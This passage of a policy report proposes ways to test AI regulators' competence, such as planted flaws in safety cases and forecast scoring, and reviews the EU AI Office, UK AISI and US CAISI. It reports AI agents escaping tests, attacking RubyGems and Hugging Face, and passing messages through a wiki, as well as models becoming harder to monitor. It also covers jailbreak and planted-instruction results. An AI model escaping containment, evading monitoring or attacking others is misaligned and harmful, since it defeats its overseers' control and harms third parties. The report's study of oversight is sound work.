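They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, without any stealth. Barrett and colleagues held Google DeepMind's safety case to the standard for deploying a model, although they were unsure whether the company had used it for that decision. An examiner could still turn each objection into a planted flaw, for example by deleting a definition or describing tests run without the tools the model will have after release.

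Suppose the Institute gets these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed dossiers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound dossiers | 3 | 17 | 20 |

It has detected 14 of 20 flaws, or 70%, and raised false alarms on three of 20 sound dossiers, or 15%. A different set of 20 flaws might have given a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, shows how different:

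interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share detected (0.7), *n* is the number of flawed dossiers (20) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from roughly 48% to 85% for the detection rate and from about 5% to 36% for the false alarm rate.

A sample this small can show that the Institute does better than guessing. Picking 17 dossiers at random would catch 14 or more of the flawed ones only about once in 1,900 attempts. But the sample can't establish that the Institute meets a pass mark of 60%, because the interval extends well below that. The Institute would have to find 17 of the 20 flaws to raise the lower end above 60%.

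The sample is also too small to rank similar regulators. If another body found 17 flaws, its detection rate would be 85%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An examiner would need about 120 flawed dossiers for each body to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true rates of 70% and 85%. Using the same dossiers for both would probably reduce that number, because neither could get an easier set.

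Breaking down the results by difficulty makes the problem worse. Suppose four of the 20 flaws were subtle and the Institute found one of them. Its true detection rate for subtle flaws could be anywhere from 5% to 70%. Yet those flaws may matter most, because the developer's own staff are likely to have caught the obvious ones. The individual cases can still be useful for training.

The test contains a far higher share of flawed dossiers than a regulator might receive in practice. The Institute made 17 flags in the test, and 14 were right. If only ten of 100 real dossiers had a serious flaw, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce seven correct flags and 13 or 14 false ones. Two-thirds of the developers whose dossiers were sent back could reasonably complain. Nobody knows the real share of flawed safety cases, so the audit office should publish both rates and let readers try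 different assumptions about it.

The Institute should get credit for flagging a flawed dossier only if it identifies the actual flaw. If it did so for only ten of the 14 flawed dossiers it flagged, its detection rate falls to 50%. The three false alarms also need checking, because a "sound" dossier may contain a flaw that the examiner missed.

### Scoring forecasts

An official who approves a model is implicitly predicting that it will not do serious harm. Most such predictions are too vague to score, but a regulator can also make precise ones and wait for the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

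Brier score = sum of (forecast − outcome)² ÷ number of forecasts

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Invented question about the next six months | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a new model pass a set test of hacking ability? | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
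| Will a developer report an agent escaping from a closed test? | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Will a freely downloadable model match today's best on that test? | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Will a particular developer publish a new safety case? | 90% | No | 0.81 |

The errors add up to 1.10, so the Brier score is 0.275, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three of the four forecasts were on the right side, but the overconfident one caused most of the error. If the officials had put that one at 60%, they would have scored 0.16. A single answer can decide the result with so few questions, so an examiner would need to ask dozens.

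Easy questions can also make officials look good. If events of a certain kind happen 10% of the time, anyone who always forecasts 10% will score about 0.09 without knowing anything else. The examiner should therefore compare the regulator with a simple rule like this, or with outsiders who answered the same questions on the same day.

To test whether officials revise their views, the examiner asks for a forecast, supplies new evidence and asks again. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model can help with a certain attack, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then see a test result that is four times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't:

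new odds = old odds × (chance of the result with the ability ÷ chance without it)

The new odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Officials who move only to 25% have updated too little, and those who jump to 95% have updated too much. Some of the evidence should be irrelevant, so that changing the estimate isn't always correct.

Real evidence seldom comes with such an exact ratio. Barrett and colleagues tried weighing Google DeepMind's evidence in this way but chose not to report exact figures in their main findings, because the inputs were very subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. An examiner should therefore grade the direction and rough size of a revision rather than the exact percentage. Barrett and colleagues also recommended that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A regulator could record such behaviour with each approval, and an examiner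 could later present it in an exercise to see whether officials reopen the case.

### Separating skill from powers and access

A regulator may fail a test because it lacked information. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. If that model turned out to have a serious fault, the institute's failure to find it beforehand would not be evidence that its testers were incompetent. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to demand documents and run its own evaluations.

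An examiner can separate the causes by running each test twice, once with the body's actual access and powers and once with everything it could reasonably need. The difference between the results shows what the missing access or powers cost. The second shortfall comes from limited skill, time or the immature science of AI evaluation. Here are invented results for the Authority, which has strong powers but no testers, and for the Institute:

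| Ability (score out of 100) | Authority | Institute now | Institute with full access and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is being built | 95 | 45 | 80 |
| Testing models | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Finding flaws in a safety case | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Detecting concealed incidents | 90 | 40 | 75 |
| Acting in time | 95 | 30 | 80 |
| Revising its view | 65 | 85 | 85 |
| **Average** | **65** | **60** | **80** |
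| **Lowest** | **10** | **30** | **70** |

Each score is the share of test cases that the body handled correctly. The score for finding flaws in a safety case should count only if false alarms stay below a set limit, such as 20%, because a body could otherwise score 100% by flagging everything.

The Institute's score for acting in time rises from 30 to 80 when the examiner lets it act as if it had legal powers, so a legislator could fix most of the problem by granting those powers, without replacing anyone. More powers would not raise the Authority's score of 10 in testing. The examiner should also check what information each body asked for, because an office that could have had the logs but never requested them has a problem with skill or initiative rather than access.

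### Counting borrowed experts

The Authority could hire contractors to test models, which may be sensible, especially for new technology. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that concerns about the AI Office's expertise become more striking in comparison with specialised private organisations. But a list of available experts is no better than a headcount as a measure of competence unless the experts can do the work when officials need them.

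A reasonable rule is to publish two scores, one for the staff alone and one that includes the outside help the regulator can get before the deadline. Suppose contractors raise the Authority's testing score from 10 to 80 but need three weeks to start. The 80 is fair for a model due in two months, but the score is still 10 for an incident that requires a decision by tomorrow. If three countries rely on the same 30 contractors, each might get only ten of them during an international incident.

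The regulator must also be able to judge the advice it gets. For its 2009 investigation, GAO registered a fictitious review committee with the US health department and named it as the reviewer for its fictitious device company. The department approved the company's formal promise to follow ethical rules. Its officials admitted that they didn't consider whether the committees on such applications were adequate, although the law required them to. An examiner could test an AI regulator similarly by planting an error in a contractor's report. The contractor's independence also matters, as the experiments with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed.

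### Average or lowest score?

In the table above, the Authority has the higher average (65 to 60) but the Institute has the higher minimum score (30 to 10), so the two measures rank them differently.

To stop a dangerous model, a regulator has to know about it, find the fault and act in time. If the scores are probabilities and the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the three scores. That is 9% for the Authority (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.95) and 12% for the Institute (0.45 × 0.90 × 0.30). The Authority has the higher average score but is slightly less likely to stop the model.

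But the lowest score can mislead too. Suppose the Authority hires a few testers and raises its testing score from 10 to 25. Its chance of stopping the model rises to about 23%, nearly twice the Institute's, yet its lowest score is still below the Institute's 30.

Taking the lowest score also exaggerates the effect of bad luck. If a regulator's true score is 70 for all six abilities and the examiner measures each with 20 cases, the lowest of the six results will be about 57 on average. A regulator that took only three of the tests would tend to look better because it had fewer chances of an unlucky result.

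It therefore seems best to publish all six scores with their intervals and set a minimum for each. An average could then help compare the bodies that meet every minimum. If an interval includes the minimum, the examiner should report the result as "not yet known" and run more cases. Putting different tests on one scale also requires choosing how to convert their scores. For example, subtracting the Brier score from 1 would give a score of 75% to someone who answered 50% to every question.

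### Cost, secrecy, realism and examiners

The staff time needed depends mainly on the length of the dossiers. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review, with six people each working roughly one day a week for three months. At that rate, 40 dossiers would take 160 person-months. The 38-person safety unit in the earlier example has 228 person-months a year for assessments, so the dossiers would use 70% of that time.

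Shorter dossiers would take much less staff time. If two officials spent two days on each, 40 would take 160 person-days, or about eight person-months. Two full-length reviews would add another eight person-months, bringing the total to 7% of the unit's assessment time. The examiner also has to write the dossiers, but several countries could share that work. This seems feasible every two or three years, though a body with five testers might manage only a few cases.

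AI could reduce some of the work of preparation. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated doubts about two industrial safety arguments, one for a car's cruise control and one for a protection system at the physics laboratory CERN. Human reviewers rated parts of each doubt as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable. An examiner could start from a good doubt and remove the evidence that answers it from the safety argument. People would still have to check that the removal created a serious flaw.

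Secrecy hinders tests with planted flaws less than it hinders reviews of real decisions, because the examiner can use published safety cases and older models. GAO designed its Energy Star test from public information. Repeating a new model's evaluation blind is harder, because the examiner needs the developer's results. The work could take place in the regulator's secure rooms, with only the scores taken out.

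Making the test realistic is a bigger problem. GAO could pose as an unknown manufacturer because the scheme had more than 2,400 real ones, but nobody could pose as a new frontier developer without attracting attention. An AI test would probably need a real developer to submit a false dossier, with legal protection and a safeguard to stop the test from affecting an actual release. The regulator could be told that two dossiers a year are tests, but not which two. One drawback is that the developer would learn something about how its regulator thinks.

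Open tests avoid that drawback, but officials may try harder than usual when they know someone is watching. This makes a bad result more informative than a good one, because officials are unlikely to do better on an ordinary day. A short dossier also leaves out much of a real review, in which officials can question the developer. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind and said that with more contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. An examiner should therefore have someone play the developer and answer questions.

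Examiners need not be more expert than the regulator they test. Someone who plants a flaw already knows where it is, so they don't have to be better at finding flaws than the person taking the test. Examiners can check forecasts against what happened, and can answer most questions of speed from dated records. This matters because more expert examiners may be very hard to find. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that, by the UK institute's own account, some model capabilities already exceed its evaluators' expertise.

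The examiners also don't all need to come from frontier AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) says that a team for its example should include at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI. Some of the people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case had never worked on a safety case before, yet the team found important weaknesses. The remaining limit is that examiners can plant only flaws that somebody has already thought of, so a regulator could find all 20 planted flaws and still miss a new kind of danger.

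## What is known about the competence of the existing bodies?

Nobody appears to have tested an AI oversight body with flawed safety cases or staged incidents, so outsiders have to judge these bodies by what they do in public. The EU's AI Office has legal powers and has issued letters and press statements since August 2026, but it does most of its technical work in private. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can't compel developers to do anything, but they publish some of their findings from model tests.

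### The AI Office's powers

Four articles of the AI Act give the European Commission most of its power over providers of general-purpose models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have someone else do so, and demand the access this requires. Article 93 lets it order a provider to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before such an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

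Lawyers and journalists disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring a request. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq puts it at 3% or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €100 million by the first account and €300 million by the second. The higher figure is probably right, because Article 101, as adopted in 2024, sets a single limit for all the offences it covers.

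In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should hear about such models before release if they comply. According to tportal, Matthieu Delescluse, who heads the Commission's AI safety unit, told an audience in London in early 2026 that the unit was already in talks with most providers of such models.

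Dialogue can be a sensible way to work, since a developer may repair a fault within days if nobody has to prove an offence. But it makes competence very hard to judge, because an office would publish nothing whether it got ten faults repaired or accepted ten weak explanations.

### The first requests for information

Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. The Commission's own statements rule out the later date. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The same day, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*,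 reported that the requests had already gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. 29 August was a Saturday, and the date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he was well placed to know when the letters arrived.

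One set of questions concerned safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. These are good questions, especially the one about recommendations, because a developer can invite outside evaluators and then ignore their advice. The other set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Most of the 30 or so letters therefore show little about how closely the office examines frontier models.

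The letters may also have missed the companies that matter most. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models received requests, but that others did not because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it means that whether a company received a request depended partly on whether it was already talking to the office. The number of requests would therefore be a poor measure of the office's scrutiny.

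The Commission's first step was also mild. Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

### Four months of enforcement

The office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations.

| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did | Days since its powers began |
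|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Sent the first requests for information | 22 |
| 7 September | Confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI | 36 |
| 11 September | Said publicly that it could recall models | 40 |
| October | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | 60 to 90 |
| By 24 November | Asked both companies for more details | Up to 114 |
| December | Was planning formal proceedings against both | 121 or more |

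Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave the warning about recalls, telling reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen thinks the Commission had not mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before. But threats are easy to make, and he also thinks a recall is unlikely.

AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* covered the October requests, the first in which the companies' names became public. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how each company had changed its safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. This last question suggests that somebody in the office was following the technical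 evidence.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Its sources were unnamed, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Sending letters within 22 days was quick, but the decisions that should follow are much slower. The attack on the AI company Hugging Face became public on 16 July, before the Commission had its powers. Even counting from 2 August, when those powers began, at least 121 days had passed by December without a decision. If a new frontier model comes out every 90 days, the wait for a decision is already more than 1.3 times the interval between releases, and the wait is growing.

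Careful legal work may explain some of the delay. Bloomberg notes that the AI Act has exemptions for research, and the models broke out during tests. The Commission may have to argue that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is harder than proving that a company ignored a letter. Opening a weak case in September and losing it in court would not have been more competent. But an office without enough skilled people would also be slow, and it's impossible to tell from the dates alone whether the delay reflects careful work or a lack of skilled staff.

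### Who found the incidents

It is even less clear how well the office can discover incidents for itself. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, Cornelißen reports, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", and news reports suggested that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The reporting duty may have worked well if the report arrived in August, but if it arrived on 6 September, the office learned of the incident from the news.

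In another case, outside researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a platform for software developers, in May. Nothing public shows whether the Commission knew about the attack during those four months. The duty to report already applied, but the Commission had no enforcement powers for most of that time.

The office has since opened more ways for information to reach it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool, a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. An incident exercise could test whether officials would recognise a good tip from these channels and act on it within a day.

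### Who defines the terms of assessment

Martino Lena argues that legal access to a developer's evidence isn't enough, because developers still decide much of what that evidence means. Most providers show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to meet their legal duties. The code lists the stages at which a company must disclose something, but the company decides what is relevant at each stage and how to describe it. A company could therefore meet the requirements while disclosing very little.

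Her clearest example comes from OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but it released the model anyway and relied on the model's underlying good behaviour as the main safeguard. Better tests would not settle whether that was acceptable, because somebody has to decide how much loss of oversight is too much, and in this case OpenAI did.

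In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Developers have less freedom than these criticisms might suggest. Martino Lena accepts that the code requires companies to justify some of their choices, such as the level of risk they will accept. The Commission can also reject a justification, demand more evidence or run its own tests. She proposes leaving these choices with developers but making them visible. The office would keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, and each developer would have to state and explain its choice at every point. Officials could then see, for example, that four developers count a model's refusals one way and a fifth counts them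 differently.

The quality of the office's own testing will matter more than any list, because a regulator that can run a good evaluation can compare a developer's definitions with its own results. The Commission is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it would not discuss details or name the models. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. ENISA also supports the part of the Commission that includes the AI Office, as Pisonero Hernández notes, so its results could reach the office. As of December 2026, no published evaluation of a frontier model by either body had been found.

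### Eighteen months without a head

The safety unit got a permanent head, Delescluse, in December 2025 after 18 months without one (Bertuzzi, 2025). The unit helped to produce the Code of Practice during that time, but a temporary manager with five other units to run has little time to recruit specialists or argue with a developer.

Delescluse has spent about two decades on EU digital policy, including telecoms and mobile roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal. His policy experience partly makes up for this, because the head of a unit that may have to bring a case against one of the world's richest companies needs to know how the Commission reaches decisions. He can rely on technical staff if he listens to them, though his lack of AI safety experience makes them more important.

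The office also took at least a year to find a lead scientific adviser, which is a long time in a field where models improve within months. Applications closed in December 2024, the post was still vacant a year later, and by August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The office wrote much of its approach to testing before he arrived, although advising on it was part of the job.

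Less senior posts attracted some strong candidates. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names the researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Keeping such people is a separate problem. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and had left by the time the office got its powers. The Commission doesn't publish the names of most of the unit's staff, so outsiders can't tell whether he was an exception.

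### The Scientific Panel

The remit of the 60-member Scientific Panel covers general-purpose models, systemic risks, model classification, evaluation methods and cross-border supervision, according to The Brussels Times. Members serve for two years. Under the AI Act, the panel can also send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU, which gives outside experts a way to start a case that officials have missed.

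The panel has a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, and held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Two regular meetings in about four months suit an advisory body, but they don't show how much work the panel can do on a case. If each of the 60 members could spare five days a year, the panel would have 300 days, or about 15 person-months, slightly more than the 12 that one thorough model assessment took in the earlier example.

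The panel therefore cannot replace staff testers, but a few of its members could be very valuable at the right moment, for instance by checking whether a developer's test would have revealed a dangerous ability. The Commission has also invited tenders for outside technical help with AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. No public information shows how soon the panel or any contractors could start on an urgent case.

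### The British institute

The AI Security Institute has to persuade developers to give it access to their models. Anthropic did not give it access before releasing Mythos 5.1, although a few days later it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena thinks Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith. But the institute could not make either decision itself, and a body that needs a developer's permission can't guarantee that it will see the most dangerous model first.

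Its skill is easier to judge than the AI Office's because it publishes test results. In November 2024 the British and American institutes reported on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to defeat its safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The jailbreaks usually worked. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed a month later.

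In its December 2025 trends report, the British institute said its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had examined. In 2026 it published evaluations of two far more capable models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a report on AI agents that take unauthorized actions.

A successful jailbreak is unusually good evidence of skill, because the developer can check whether the model gave the forbidden answer. Failed attempts are much harder to interpret, because the testers may have used the wrong prompts. The institute also chooses what to publish, and some results may be too sensitive to release, so outsiders don't see its worst tests and may not see its best ones.

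The institute's evaluations can still affect what developers do. A company that hears about a jailbreak before release has good reason to fix it, if only to avoid embarrassment. But the institute can't stop a company that decides to release the model anyway.

### The American centre

CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. Under the first two, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, it could test major new models before and after release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and made it the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable national security risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models as well as American ones.

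A good example of the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

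CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent to test its models, because anyone can download and run them. A body without legal powers can test such models as freely as one with them, and other researchers can repeat its work. To test models that a company keeps on its own computers, CAISI depends on agreements that the developer could decline to renew, and on a government that could change its mandate again. A narrower mandate also makes gaps in CAISI's record harder to interpret. If it publishes nothing about large-scale manipulation, for example, that may be because nobody asked it to look.

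### Independence

All three bodies belong to governments that want a successful AI industry. The AI Office promotes the use of AI as well as supervising developers, the British institute is part of the technology ministry, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but an evaluation is more convincing when the government that paid for it would have preferred a different answer. CAISI's criticism of a Chinese rival is less convincing in this respect, because the US government presumably welcomed it.

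The AI Office is under the most visible pressure, partly because it can penalize companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. If the Commission opens them anyway, that will be some evidence of independence, though not of technical skill. If it doesn't, outsiders won't know whether it lacked evidence or gave in to pressure. Its treatment of Mistral, the leading French developer, would be another useful test because the pressure would come from inside the EU.

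The pressure on the British institute and CAISI is less overt and comes from their need for developers' goodwill. They have published criticisms of safeguards, which suggests that this need has not silenced them, but outsiders cannot see what they left out.

### Can governments hire enough experts?

Pessimists point first to pay. Transformer reported salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 for posts at the AI Office, with very little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The top of the office's range is at most 12% of a seven-figure salary. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organisation Pour Demain told Politico, according to tportal, that the Commission also needs to offer secure contracts and direct lines of communication. Experts may accept lower pay for important work, but probably not if their warnings take three months to reach someone who can act on them.

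Both bodies have still managed to hire experts, which gives some reason for optimism. The British institute recruited experienced staff from AI companies within months, and the AI Office attracted researchers from Google and Oxford. But governments also compete with one another for the same few people. Grosse-Holz's move from the British institute in London to the AI Office in Brussels, for example, did not increase the total number of experts at the two bodies.

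*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes instead that government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over how their customers used the models. A private certifier could pay market salaries and change its standards without waiting for a legislature. If several certifiers competed, one that found a better way to test models could show the others.

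Developers would choose among certifiers and might pick the most lenient, as in Gujarat's old system of pollution audits. Because there are only a handful of developers, losing one client could also ruin a certifier. The legal protection makes mistakes more serious, because if a careless certifier approves a dangerous model, the victims may have nobody to sue.

Under Ball's plan, the government would still need experts to notice when a certifier was doing a bad job. The American aviation regulator failed to notice this with Boeing's work on the 737 MAX. Overseeing three certifiers should take fewer people than testing every model, so the plan could reduce the government's shortage of experts without ending it.

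The case for public oversight is strongest where the work requires classified information or legal force, because a private body can't easily obtain secrets about weapons and can't order a recall. The case is weakest for routine testing, which a well-paid private team might do better. A mixed system therefore seems more plausible than either extreme. The AI Office already has a version of one, with its staff, its panel and its contractors, but the Commission's outside experts work for the regulator, while Ball's certifiers would have developers as their customers.

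### What each body has shown

The table rates the evidence that each of the three bodies has the six abilities from the proposed tests. "Shown" means outsiders can examine a result or a dated action, and "claimed" means they have only the body's word or stated plans. "Unknown" means the evidence discussed here does not settle whether a body has the ability, so the body may well have done good work in private.

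| Ability | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is being built | Claimed, through legal notifications and private talks | Shown only for models that developers lent it | Shown only for models that developers lent it |
| Testing models independently | Claimed, with test environments still being built | Shown | Shown |
| Finding flaws in a safety case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
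| Detecting concealed incidents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Acting in time | Shown for sending requests, unknown for decisions | Unknown, and it has no power to give orders | Unknown, and it has no power to give orders |
| Revising its view | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A ranking by total staff would put the AI Office, with 145 people, almost level with the British institute, which was last widely reported to have more than 150. It would miss the largest difference between them, which is that the AI Office has the power to recall a model while the British institute has a public record of testing models. If we count only the AI Office's 38-person safety unit, the British institute is about four times as large, and a ranking by staff would put it far ahead on acting in time, even though it can't order a developer to do anything.

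CAISI can't be placed in that ranking without a comparable figure for its staff, and its published tests wouldn't affect its position anyway.
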